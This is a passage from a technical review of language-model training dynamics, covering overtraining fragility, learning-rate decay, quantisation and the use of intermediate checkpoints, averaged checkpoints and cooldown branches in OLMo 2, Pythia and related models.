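The results also depend on how answers are scored. All 15 stage 2 runs that finished above 50% with random rewards fell below 50% when the answer also had to be on a separate line in the requested format, and 11 of them fell to zero.

Results on two other tasks suggest that the change may not be limited to school mathematics. In one, the model has to look up where invented people live. With correct rewards, it already reached 97.5% at 462 billion tokens. With random rewards, its accuracy stayed near chance (25%) at most stage 1 checkpoints but reached about 80% at three of the four stage 2 checkpoints. Dolmino can't have supplied the facts, although the model could have learned from it how to answer such questions. On Python problems with correct rewards, most stage 1 runs stayed near zero, but every stage 2 run reached at least 16.5%. Olmo 3 7B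 showed the same order on arithmetic, with large gains from random rewards appearing later in mid-training. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, gained little from random rewards at any checkpoint tested, up to 10.75 trillion tokens.

Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, tracked how word meanings are arranged in OLMo 2 1B during training. They compared 15 checkpoints from stage 1 and five from each of three stage 2 runs, using the models' vectors for words such as "break", "cut" and "run" in different sentences. Their method connects vectors that lie within a set distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge. The resulting curve describes how the meanings are grouped, and it does not depend on the size or orientation of the vectors.

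In stage 1, the structure moved irregularly away from that of the untrained model. In stage 2, the checkpoints differed while the learning rate was high and converged as it approached zero. Smaller updates would produce that pattern even if the model had stopped learning anything about words, just as the probes in Pythia turned less as its learning rate fell. Ashoff and Rodu also measured each run against fixed references, the last stage 1 checkpoint and a set of equally spaced points, rather than against the other runs. Runs can end up equally far from a reference and still have different structures, so comparing the three endpoints directly would give better evidence of convergence.

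They also describe the 1B model as an average of the three runs, whereas Ai2 says it came from a single run without averaging. Comparing the released weights with the last checkpoint of each run would show which account is right.

### What remains untested inside the network

Nearly all the evidence on internal structure in OLMo 2's stage 2 comes from ordinary mid-training, where the data and the learning rate change together. The OLMo 2 team annealed on the old data, and Eguchi and colleagues trained on new data at a fixed learning rate, but both reported only benchmark scores. Neither looked for retrieval heads, circuits or features. Liu and colleagues compared the representations of models trained on old and new data under the same schedule, but only in models of up to 1 billion parameters and without a fixed-rate version.

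Adding new data to a decay test of OLMo 2 7B's retrieval heads would give the full design. The four branches could start at about 2.3 trillion tokens, when these heads are numerous and the learning rate is still 61.5% of its peak. Starting at the end of stage 1 would weaken the test, because the fixed learning rate would already be low. At 50 billion tokens each, the branches would use 200 billion tokens, about 5% of stage 1.

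If the heads disappear in both branches where the learning rate decays and survive in both where it stays fixed, the falling rate removes them. If they disappear in both branches with new data, the new data remove them. If they disappear only in ordinary mid-training, removing them requires both changes. The branch with neither change is essential because the number of heads also dropped briefly during stage 1, when the recipe did not change. For the same reason, each branch should be run with at least two data orders and have several saved checkpoints. Olmo 3 would need another branch in which the rate rises before it decays, as it does in that model's mid-training.

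## Experiments with very large token budgets

When a model trains far past the compute-optimal number of tokens, its scores on ordinary benchmarks mostly keep improving, but more and more slowly. Several studies have also found that heavily trained models lose more of their abilities when someone later changes their weights, for example by fine-tuning. This fragility could be a sign of a new training stage, but researchers disagree about whether it comes from the number of tokens or from the falling learning rate.

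### Diminishing returns in completed runs

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages, using a separate run with a complete learning-rate decay for each budget. The 1B model's average score on multiple-choice benchmarks rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, but increasing the budget to 160 billion added less than a point. They conclude that gains flatten at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, or four to eight times the compute-optimal number.

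They then trained the 1B models on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, fine-tuned them on worked problems, and finished with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved afterwards. The other tasks cover code, logic, tables and common sense.

| Pretraining tokens | Maths, one answer | Maths, majority of 16 answers | Other tasks, one answer | Other tasks, majority of 16 | Other tasks, any of 16 correct |
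|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B | 18.0 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 65.3 |
| 160B | 17.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 64.9 |
| 320B | 20.1 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 62.6 |

Between 160 and 320 billion tokens, two of the scores outside mathematics fall, by 1.7 and 2.3 points. That is weak evidence of harm, since the single-answer score doesn't fall and another random seed might reverse drops this small. The mathematics scores gain more from the last doubling of the budget than from the one before, so they aren't levelling off.

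Model size also affects where returns diminish. At 80 billion tokens, the 4B model scored 20.0% on the majority-of-16 mathematics test, slightly below the 1B model. At 160 billion tokens, the 4B model scored 34.8% and the 1B model scored 22.5%. The 4B model had then trained on only 40 tokens per parameter.

### Catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-1B

The largest EvoLM budget gives the 1B model 320 tokens per parameter, about as many as Pythia-1.0B. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger budget, using six public checkpoints of the original OLMo-1B trained on 41 billion to 3.1 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning) or on questions about images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task.

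Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After instruction tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, the checkpoint at 3.1 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one at 2.35 trillion on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the answers with those of a reference model. It was also about 2% worse on general benchmarks such as ARC, and so level with a model pretrained on half as many tokens. After image training, later checkpoints did better on the image tasks but lost more of their earlier abilities. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they lost so much that more pretraining made the final model worse.

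Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and place its start at about 2.5 trillion tokens. The figure is approximate because they tested no checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens.

The paper did not find the effect in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It calls this model OLMo-7B in places, but the checkpoints it lists belong to OLMo 2 7B. This result doesn't rule out the effect in larger models, because OLMo 2 7B had trained on only about 410 tokens per parameter at 3 trillion tokens, while OLMo-1B had trained on about 2,500 when its results began to fall. OLMo 2 7B would need about 18 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

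OLMo 2 1B, which finishes main pretraining at about 2,800 tokens per parameter, is a better comparison. Nathan Lambert, a member of the OLMo team, writes in *OLMo 2 1B training lessons* that the base model's benchmark scores were middling, so the team left it unreleased for months while trying to improve the pretraining. When they compared post-trained versions, the results were far better than they had expected and competitive with recent models of similar size. Heavy overtraining evidently didn't ruin the model for post-training, but Lambert doesn't compare it with an earlier checkpoint, which might have done better.

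### Growing sensitivity to weight changes

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to a model's weights does more damage the longer the model has trained. To test this, they trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each token budget had its own cosine schedule, which lowered the learning rate to zero.

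They first added random noise to the weights, scaled to the size of the weights at the start of training so that every model received an equally large change. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on held-out web text. In the 30M models, the same noise raised perplexity more when the model had trained on more tokens. As the token budget grew, the perplexity of the noisy models therefore fell at first, while pretraining was still producing large gains, and later rose. With stronger noise, it began to rise at a smaller budget.

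Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave a similar pattern. With the rate tuned separately for each model, web-text perplexity still eventually rose for four of the six tasks shown, including mathematics and code. For two tasks, the models also became worse at the new task itself. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning often avoided the damage, but the model then learned less.

The model's underlying sensitivity grows gradually, and the turning point depends on the size of the change to its weights. A checkpoint can be past the turning point for a large change and well short of it for a small one, so the turning point is not the onset of a developmental stage in the usual sense.

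Springer and colleagues also analyse a simple network of two linear layers, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the network now has one more pattern that noise can disturb. With noise of variance γ² and d values per layer, this adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss, so in the idealised case

change in noisy loss = σ(2dγ² − σ).

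If 2dγ² is 1, learning a pattern of strength 4 lowers the noisy loss by 12 and learning one of strength 2 lowers it by 2, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Once only weak patterns remain, further training makes the noisy model worse. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. They also show that penalising large changes during fine-tuning delays the decline, but the model learns the task somewhat less well.

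This theory does not involve a falling learning rate. If it describes real language models, they should become more sensitive with more training even at a constant learning rate.

### Token count or learning-rate decay

Qi and colleagues object that intermediate checkpoints, such as those of OLMo-1B, may perform poorly because their learning rates have not finished decaying. Incomplete decay alone can't explain why the earlier checkpoints did better after fine-tuning, because it should put them at a disadvantage. The objection is stronger if decay itself makes a model fragile. The checkpoint at 3.1 trillion tokens could then have done worse because of its lower learning rate rather than its additional text.

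The controlled small-model runs address the original objection well because all of them were complete. They don't fully separate the effect of token count from that of learning-rate decay, though, because a longer cosine schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates. In Springer and colleagues' setup, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for less than 1 billion tokens in the shortest run and about 24 billion in the longest.

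The length of the decay seems to matter. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and varied only the length of the decay. Decaying over 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning code during fine-tuning and retaining the ability to predict web text. In their cosine runs, sensitivity grew with the token budget. This repeats the earlier result but is not an independent replication, because three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study.

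The clearest evidence about the effect of token count alone comes from models that spend most of their training at a constant learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3, an open 3B model, for a fixed number of steps. The loss of general ability from fine-tuning increased suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Until then, fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations by about the same amount at every checkpoint. SmolLM3 had trained on about 10 trillion tokens by that point, or 3,300 per parameter, which is more than OLMo-1B had when its results began to decline. In this run, heavy overtraining at a constant rate did not make the model noticeably more fragile.

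Rofin and colleagues explain the jump by sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss on the original text rises by approximately

½ × κ × ‖Δ‖²,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the largest curvature tends to grow until it reaches about 2/η, beyond which training becomes unstable. Cutting the rate to a tenth would therefore allow ten times as much curvature. Language models use a more complicated optimizer, but Rofin and colleagues found that their estimate of sharpness stayed flat in SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B while the rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

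Curvature is probably only part of the explanation. Springer and colleagues found that large weight changes did considerably more damage than the formula predicts, while Watts and colleagues found that it usually predicted too much damage. The studies used different models and fine-tuning data, so both could be right, but the formula clearly gives only rough estimates.

A direct test holds the token count fixed and changes only the schedule. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with 1B and 8B models in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Without decay, the models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower on benchmarks, respectively, than the best models with decay. After instruction tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, though the 1B advantage is small enough to be chance.

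Yano and colleagues also added mid-training on OLMo 2's data to models pretrained at a constant learning rate. During this stage, they either kept the rate constant or lowered it to zero. The constant-rate versions scored 0.8 points higher at 1B and 2.5 points higher at 8B after instruction tuning. They report that constant-rate models again did best after instruction tuning when pretraining lasted for 2 trillion tokens. These comparisons are good evidence that decay can make a model less suitable for fine-tuning, but they don't rule out a separate effect of token count.

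### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding changes the weights slightly and usually raises the loss. Two groups concluded in 2024 that quantisation does more damage to models trained on more tokens, which would make it less useful as training runs grow.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that those results mostly reflect the learning-rate schedule. They measured quantization error as the relative increase in loss after rounding to 3 or 4 bits. In SmolLM3, the error grew at first, stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In OLMo 2, the error grew slowly during stage 1 and quickly during stage 2, when the data also changed. The averaged models had less error than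 any of the runs that went into them.

One experiment tested the effect of token count separately from that of learning-rate decay. It trained a 160M model with Pythia's specifications at a constant learning rate, with cooldown branches producing finished models at budgets from 12 to 100 billion tokens. The error rose sharply during every cooldown and ended at about the same level regardless of the budget. Another experiment repeated one from 2024. With cosine schedules, the error increased with the token budget, as it had in the earlier study. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it did not increase at 160M and increased only slowly at 70M.

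The slow increase at 70M suggests that the number of training tokens still has some effect in very small models. At any given budget, the 70M model has trained on more than twice as many tokens per parameter as the 160M model. In Watts and colleagues' 60M models, 4-bit rounding also did the most damage at the largest budgets, up to 3,200 tokens per parameter, even with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. However, their decay took up a fixed share of each run, so it lasted longer in runs with larger budgets. Fixed-length cooldowns at budgets up to several thousand tokens per parameter would show how much of the increase comes from the number of tokens.

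The peak learning rate matters as well as the final rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher peak rates gave less quantisation error. In one comparison, a cosine run with a higher peak had less error than warmup-stable-decay runs, even though its rate was lower near the end.

### Remedies

If sharpness makes models fragile, training them towards flatter regions should make them less so. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so for OLMo 2 1B they used it only during 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

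Before fine-tuning, the resulting model scored 42.9 on benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for a model trained in the ordinary way. It lost 31% less performance than the ordinary model when fine-tuned on a mathematics dataset, and 35% less when fine-tuned on general instructions. It also lost 40% less when rounded to 4 bits. The paper claims an improvement on all four fine-tuning datasets in its results section, but excludes the music dataset in its conclusion.

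Changes that take less compute also work to some extent. In Watts and colleagues' 60M models, raising the peak learning rate reduced forgetting even when it made the base model worse. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a constant-rate run of their 160M model. After rounding to 3 bits, the averaged model had a lower loss than any of the models from cooldown branches.

Other remedies leave pretraining unchanged. Rofin and colleagues compared fine-tuning learning rates in four 1B models and found that lower rates preserved more general ability for the same training loss on the new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, in OLMo-1B checkpoints, moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss reduced the decline from overtraining, as did mixing in some pretraining text throughout fine-tuning. Part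 of the damage therefore comes from how abruptly the training changes. Because these tests used the same OLMo-1B run, they can't show whether the number of training tokens or learning-rate decay made its later checkpoints fragile.

### Small Pythia models

Although the smallest Pythia models trained on only 300 billion tokens, the controlled runs suggest that trillions aren't necessary for the effect. Springer and colleagues found it in 30M models with budgets of up to 128 billion tokens, or 4,300 per parameter, the same ratio at which Pythia-70M ends. (They describe 30 million as the count without embeddings, but the listed layer dimensions give at most 14 million without them and around 30 million with them.)

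Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M are therefore likely to become more fragile late in training, though the effect may be smaller than in models whose learning rate is annealed to zero, because theirs falls only to 10% of its peak. As with Pythia's other late changes, finding greater fragility wouldn't show what caused it.

Pythia's 6.9B and 12B models would be a better test, since their training stops not far past the compute-optimal point. Researchers could add the same noise to each model's checkpoints at 136 and 300 billion tokens. If the noise did much more damage at 300 billion, heavy overtraining could not be the reason, and the falling learning rate would be a more likely explanation.

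This fragility is different from the late decline of Pythia's small models, which get worse even without any change to their weights after training. Perplexity without added noise kept falling up to the largest budget in Springer and colleagues' 30M models, which have a width of 384, compared with 512 for Pythia-70M. A narrow model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter therefore doesn't have to decline. Pythia-70M trained on more than twice as many tokens, with different data and a different schedule, and any of these differences could have contributed to its decline. Annealing the learning rate to zero could also have hidden a small decline in the 30M models.

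Growing sensitivity also complicates studies that disable parts of a model at successive checkpoints. If disabling an attention head does more damage later in training, the head may have become more important, or the whole model may have become easier to disrupt. Disabling random heads at the same checkpoint, as Bayram did with the finished OLMo 2 7B, helps separate these explanations. Reporting each effect as a share of the total effect, as Tigges and colleagues did, also reduces the problem.

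## Tests of which checkpoints can stand in for finished models

Few groups can afford to train a separate 7B model for every token count they want to study, so research on long training usually treats intermediate checkpoints as if they were finished models. These checkpoints are good enough for picking the better of two training datasets, and they improve the fit of scaling laws. But after fine-tuning, they can be much worse at mathematics than finished models trained on the same amount of text.

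### Full runs against checkpoints with the same token count

Qi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained 1B models on complete schedules of 20 and 40 billion tokens and compared them with checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They then fine-tuned all four models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results as percentages.

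| Model | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Level 1, one answer | Level 1, any of 16 correct | Level 2, one answer | Level 2, any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, full run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20B, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40B, full run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40B, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints are only 0.3 to 0.4 points behind the full runs. After fine-tuning, the full run at 40 billion tokens solves almost twice as many Level 1 problems as the checkpoint when each model has 16 attempts.

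MATH's test set has 437 problems at Level 1 and 894 at Level 2. The paper doesn't give these totals, but 15 of the 16 MATH scores in the table correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of them. At 40 billion tokens, the full run solved about 78 Level 1 problems and the checkpoint solved about 41. The approximate 95% interval for the difference is 4 to 13 percentage points at Level 1 and 3 to 9 at Level 2. At 20 billion tokens, the Level 2 difference could be due to chance. The single-answer scores are based on too few correct answers to show much. For example, the Level 1 scores of 2.97% and 1.37% correspond to 13 and 6 problems.

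These intervals account only for the choice of problems. Qi and colleagues trained one model per schedule, and both checkpoints come from the same run, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would change with another seed. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1B models with three seeds each and found that accuracy on most benchmarks could vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The small gap before fine-tuning could easily be due to the seed. A gap of 8.6 points is harder to explain that way, though sampled answers to mathematics problems may vary more between seeds than multiple-choice scores do.

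The learning rate is the obvious explanation for the gap. Under the published settings, the long run was still at 94% of its peak rate at 40 billion tokens. The length of warmup also differed, because it was set to the first 10% of each run. In the long run it lasted 16 billion tokens, so the checkpoint at 20 billion had only recently reached the peak rate. Qi and colleagues also mention data repetition as something the checkpoints missed, but their web corpus has about 1.3 trillion tokens, so none of these runs needed to repeat data.

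The checkpoints also give a misleading picture of development. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, the full runs' scores with 16 attempts hardly change, while the checkpoints' scores fall from 11.4% to 9.4% on Level 1 and from 12.6% to 8.7% on Level 2. A researcher who had only the checkpoints might conclude that more pretraining made it harder to teach the model mathematics.

The result seems to conflict with that of Yano and colleagues, whose models did better after instruction tuning when pretraining had no learning-rate decay. The two studies used different fine-tuning data and tests. Also, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned at only one learning rate, a twentieth of the pretraining peak, and a model that has not been annealed may need a different rate. Fine-tuning both kinds of model at several rates and scoring them on both sets of tests would help explain the disagreement.

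### Scaling laws and the choice of data

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, reached a much more favourable view of intermediate checkpoints. They collected training losses from 485 models, including Pythia and the original OLMo, and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws of the form

L = e^E + e^A / N^α + e^B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. For each family, they fitted the law to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the largest. Including intermediate checkpoints made the predictions considerably more accurate, provided that they left out roughly the first 10% of each run. They could usually estimate a model's final loss from about the first third of its own training.

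The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it makes the same prediction for a finished model and for a checkpoint with the same N and D. Choshen and colleagues call treating them alike unprincipled. It works partly because fairly large errors are acceptable in scaling laws. The best typical error was about 4%, and repeated runs of one model can differ by up to 3.5%. In the earlier example of two schedules at 300 billion tokens, the unfinished run's predicted loss was only 1.3% higher than the finished run's. An error of that size does little harm, and the extra data points from checkpoints reduce the noise.

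The test also favours checkpoints. Choshen and colleagues scored each prediction on the largest model's losses from 30% of its run onwards, so most of the target losses also came from unfinished models.

Research groups use checkpoints in different ways. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, found that only 29 of 51 reported how they had used them. Some papers drop early checkpoints, and others interpolate between checkpoints. Magnusson and colleagues use only finished models to predict loss from compute, because accounting for the schedule would require more constants. They then use all checkpoints to predict accuracy from loss, which assumes that a given loss goes with the same accuracy whether or not the model has been annealed.

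Their main experiment tested whether small models can show which dataset will be best for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, at 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1B model. With finished 150M models, this was true for about 80% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. Intermediate checkpoints predicted the better dataset as well as finished models trained with the same amount of compute.

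This doesn't contradict EvoLM's result, because the models compared here differ in size and token count. At equal compute, a partly trained model is larger than a finished one. Predictions also depend on the benchmark. Results from tiny models were enough to predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the 1B runs themselves gave better-than-chance predictions.

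A checkpoint can rank models correctly and still understate how good they are. Suppose a finished model scores F and its checkpoint scores b points less. For datasets X and Y, the difference between the checkpoints' scores is

(F_X − F_Y) − (b_X − b_Y).

If two finished models would score 50 and 48, and their checkpoints score 5 and 4.5 points lower, the checkpoints score 45 and 43.5. The ranking is right, but both scores are far too low. The ranking changes only if the difference in bias is larger than the real difference between the models. For example, if the first checkpoint scores 5 points lower and the second only 2, they score 45 and 46.

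Checkpoints are likely to understate their finished models by similar amounts when the models are the same size and at the same point in the same schedule, as in DataDecide. The amount can differ between model sizes, because larger models gain more from annealing. It also changes within a single run. OLMo 2 7B's learning rate falls throughout stage 1, so its later checkpoints understate the finished model by less. A curve through the raw checkpoints therefore overstates how much the model gained from the later text.

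### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

Averaging checkpoints cancels some of the noise from a high learning rate, but in constant-rate runs it recovers only part of the benefit of a cooldown. Averaging came closer to matching finished models in a long cosine run of a 210M model. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues found that the averaged checkpoints from this run had nearly the same losses as completed shorter cosine runs.

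In *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoint averaging on longer runs. Most of their experiments used Villanova 2B, a multilingual model with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. They averaged 15 checkpoints saved about 4 billion tokens apart and measured accuracy on a group of common benchmarks.

| Tokens | Constant rate | Constant rate, averaged | After decay | After decay, averaged |
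|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629B | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,342B | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2,306B | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Averaging the constant-rate checkpoints closes the whole gap to the decayed model at 629 billion tokens, about 90% of it at 1,342 billion and 70% at 2,306 billion. The decline may reflect differences between the decay phases rather than the length of the run. The first decay stopped at 10% of the peak learning rate, while the later two went down to 1%. Villanova's annealing phase also used a better data mix, and averaging can't reproduce the effect of better data.

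Curci and colleagues then averaged checkpoints of three other model families. The last three columns show the change in points from averaging 5, 10 or 15 checkpoints. The learning rates for Pythia and Olmo 3 follow from their schedules.

| Model | Tokens | Learning rate, share of peak | Score | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 125B | 67% | 63.0 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300B | 10% | 65.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
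| Pythia-6.9B | 125B | 67% | 64.9 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300B | 10% | 67.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 125B | 67% | 65.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Pythia-12B | 300B | 10% | 68.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| SmolLM3 | 8,116B | 100% | 58.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| SmolLM3 | 11,136B | End of decay | 60.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,200B | 88% | 71.2 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
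| Olmo 3 7B | 5,927B | 10% | 73.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Averaging stops helping when the learning rate is low, because neighbouring checkpoints are then almost identical. In Villanova, the distance between checkpoints and the gain from averaging them had a correlation of 0.93. Both the distance and the gain shrink as the learning rate falls, so the correlation is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks.

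Averaging can also go wrong when the checkpoints are too far apart. SmolLM3's public checkpoints are 94 billion tokens apart, so 15 of them span about 1.4 trillion tokens and include weights from a much less trained model. When Pythia has trained on 125 billion tokens, 15 checkpoints span almost half of its training so far. When Olmo 3 7B has trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 15 checkpoints span only 5% of its training so far, and the larger average worked best there. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as Pythia-6.9B's gain at the end of training, could be noise, because there was only one run of each model.

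Averaging and annealing don't combine well. When Curci and colleagues averaged Villanova's checkpoints and then decayed the learning rate, the model did no better overall than one decayed from a single checkpoint, as one would expect if averaging and decay mostly remove the same noise. Averaging a decayed model with its constant-rate counterpart gave a lower score than the decayed model alone.

### Cooldown branches and training without a schedule

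A cooldown branch anneals the model itself, so it is a closer substitute for a full run. Hägele and colleagues compared cooldown branches with full cosine runs for models of 33 to 360 million parameters at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. Branches and full runs ended with almost the same loss, and averaged checkpoints did slightly worse than either. Each token count needed its own cosine run, but a model's branches shared one long run, so they needed about half the total compute. The team estimates that the original Chinchilla study could have used 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

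Defazio (2026) found in *ScheduleFree+* that warmup-stable-decay schedules consistently ended with a higher loss than a learning rate that fell linearly over the whole run. The choice of baseline may explain much of the disagreement with Hägele and colleagues, who mostly compared cooldowns with a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of its peak learning rate. Defazio found that this schedule does worse than a linear decay to zero. A cooldown branch can therefore match the kind of full run Pythia had and still fall slightly short of the best possible full run.

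Defazio's own method makes a branch unnecessary. It keeps a running average x of the weights throughout training and computes each update at a point that is mostly the average:

y = (1 − β)z + βx,

where z is the latest set of weights and β is typically about 0.9. The average x is the model one uses, and it is ready at any point without a cooldown. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a 120M model reached the loss of a linear-decay run in 31% less training. This is different from averaging saved checkpoints, because the average affects every later update. Researchers therefore can't apply the method to existing runs such as OLMo 2's.

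A suite of models trained this way would be useful for studying development, since a late drop in the learning rate couldn't produce an apparent stage. For a 500M model trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple curve fitted to the losses between 5% and 15% of the run closely predicted the rest. But the longest runs still use a schedule for β, which rises from 0.8 to 0.965 over the planned length, so a model halfway through might differ from one that finished a run half as long. Defazio's comparisons also cover only loss, not abilities or internal structure.

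### A finished model at 1 trillion tokens

A researcher might want to know how OLMo 2 7B would have turned out if Ai2 had planned a 1-trillion-token run on the same stage 1 data. At the public checkpoint nearest to 1 trillion tokens, the learning rate is still about 91% of its peak, while a cosine schedule planned for that length would have ended at 10%.

The table compares four substitutes. The compute estimates assume six operations per parameter for each token and GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations per second. The losses are calculated from Tissue and colleagues' annealing law with the constants for their 594M model, so they are only a rough guide for a 7B model.

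| Substitute | New training | GPU-hours | Predicted loss, compared with full run | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw checkpoint | None | 0 | 0.048 higher | Understates abilities, probably most after fine-tuning |
| Average of 15 checkpoints up to 1T | None | 0 | Not covered by the law | Incomplete noise removal; centred about 30B tokens too early |
| Cooldown branch from 900B to 1T | 100B tokens | 3,000 | 0.022 lower | More time at a high rate than in a full run |
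| Separate full run | 1T tokens | 30,000 | – | Depends on one seed |

The raw checkpoint has spent more time at a high learning rate than the full run would have, which lowers its predicted loss by 0.019. But the missing annealing raises it by 0.067, so the checkpoint's predicted loss is 0.048 higher than the full run's. The cooldown branch keeps most of the benefit of the high rate and is also annealed, so its predicted loss is slightly lower than the full run's. As in the earlier example, this prediction assumes that both runs have the same peak rate.

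The effect on benchmarks is harder to estimate. When Ai2 annealed OLMo 2 7B on its stage 1 data at 4 trillion tokens, the multiple-choice average rose by 4.4 points, even though the learning rate had already fallen to 20% of its peak. The raw checkpoint at 1 trillion tokens could therefore score several points below an annealed version, a much larger gap than EvoLM showed before fine-tuning. For averaged checkpoints, the nearest evidence is Olmo 3 7B at 1.2 trillion tokens, where averaging added 1.0 to 1.4 points. The gains from annealing and averaging come from different benchmarks, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the bias that remains after averaging.

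The branch should train on the same text that the original run used between 900 billion and 1 trillion tokens, in the same order. Otherwise, a difference between the branch and the raw checkpoint could come from the text. The last checkpoint in the average should also be the one at 1 trillion tokens, since later checkpoints have seen more text. The branch could instead start at 950 billion tokens, which would halve its training compute. Ai2 used 50 billion tokens for each of the 7B's stage 2 runs, so a decay of that length is at least practical.

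Branches save more training when a study needs several finished models. Training models separately to 1, 2, 3 and 4 trillion tokens would take 10 trillion tokens in total, but only 1 trillion if each branch covers the last 10%. However, OLMo 2 7B's learning rate is down to about 41% of its peak at 3 trillion tokens, so later branches would have less left to anneal. LLM-jp-4 8B's constant-rate run avoids this problem because every branch starts from the same learning rate.

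### One stage 2 endpoint or the released average

The released OLMo 2 7B is an average of three stage 2 runs, so researchers also have to choose between the average and the endpoint of a single run. The average is the right choice for studying the model that people use, but a single endpoint is better for studying how a model changes during training, because researchers can trace it back through earlier checkpoints to the first. Comparing it with the other two endpoints then shows how much the outcome depends on the order of the stage 2 data.

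Averaging can change the results. For example, it lowered the school mathematics score for one of OLMo 2's candidate mixes. Among Villanova's annealed models, a model averaged from three runs with different data scored 57.4, while the best single run scored 57.1.

Averaging could also help explain why Bayram found far fewer retrieval heads in the finished OLMo 2 7B than late in stage 1. If the finished model was the released average, averaging may have removed some of them, in addition to any effect of the learning rate or the data. Counting the heads in each of the three endpoints would test this without new training. OLMo 2 1B doesn't require a choice between an average and separate endpoints because, according to Ai2, it had only one stage 2 run.

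### Matching the checkpoint to the question

The tests of substitute checkpoints measured loss, benchmark scores and mathematics performance after fine-tuning. They did not cover memorisation or circuits, so researchers studying those have to rely on general knowledge about training when choosing a checkpoint.

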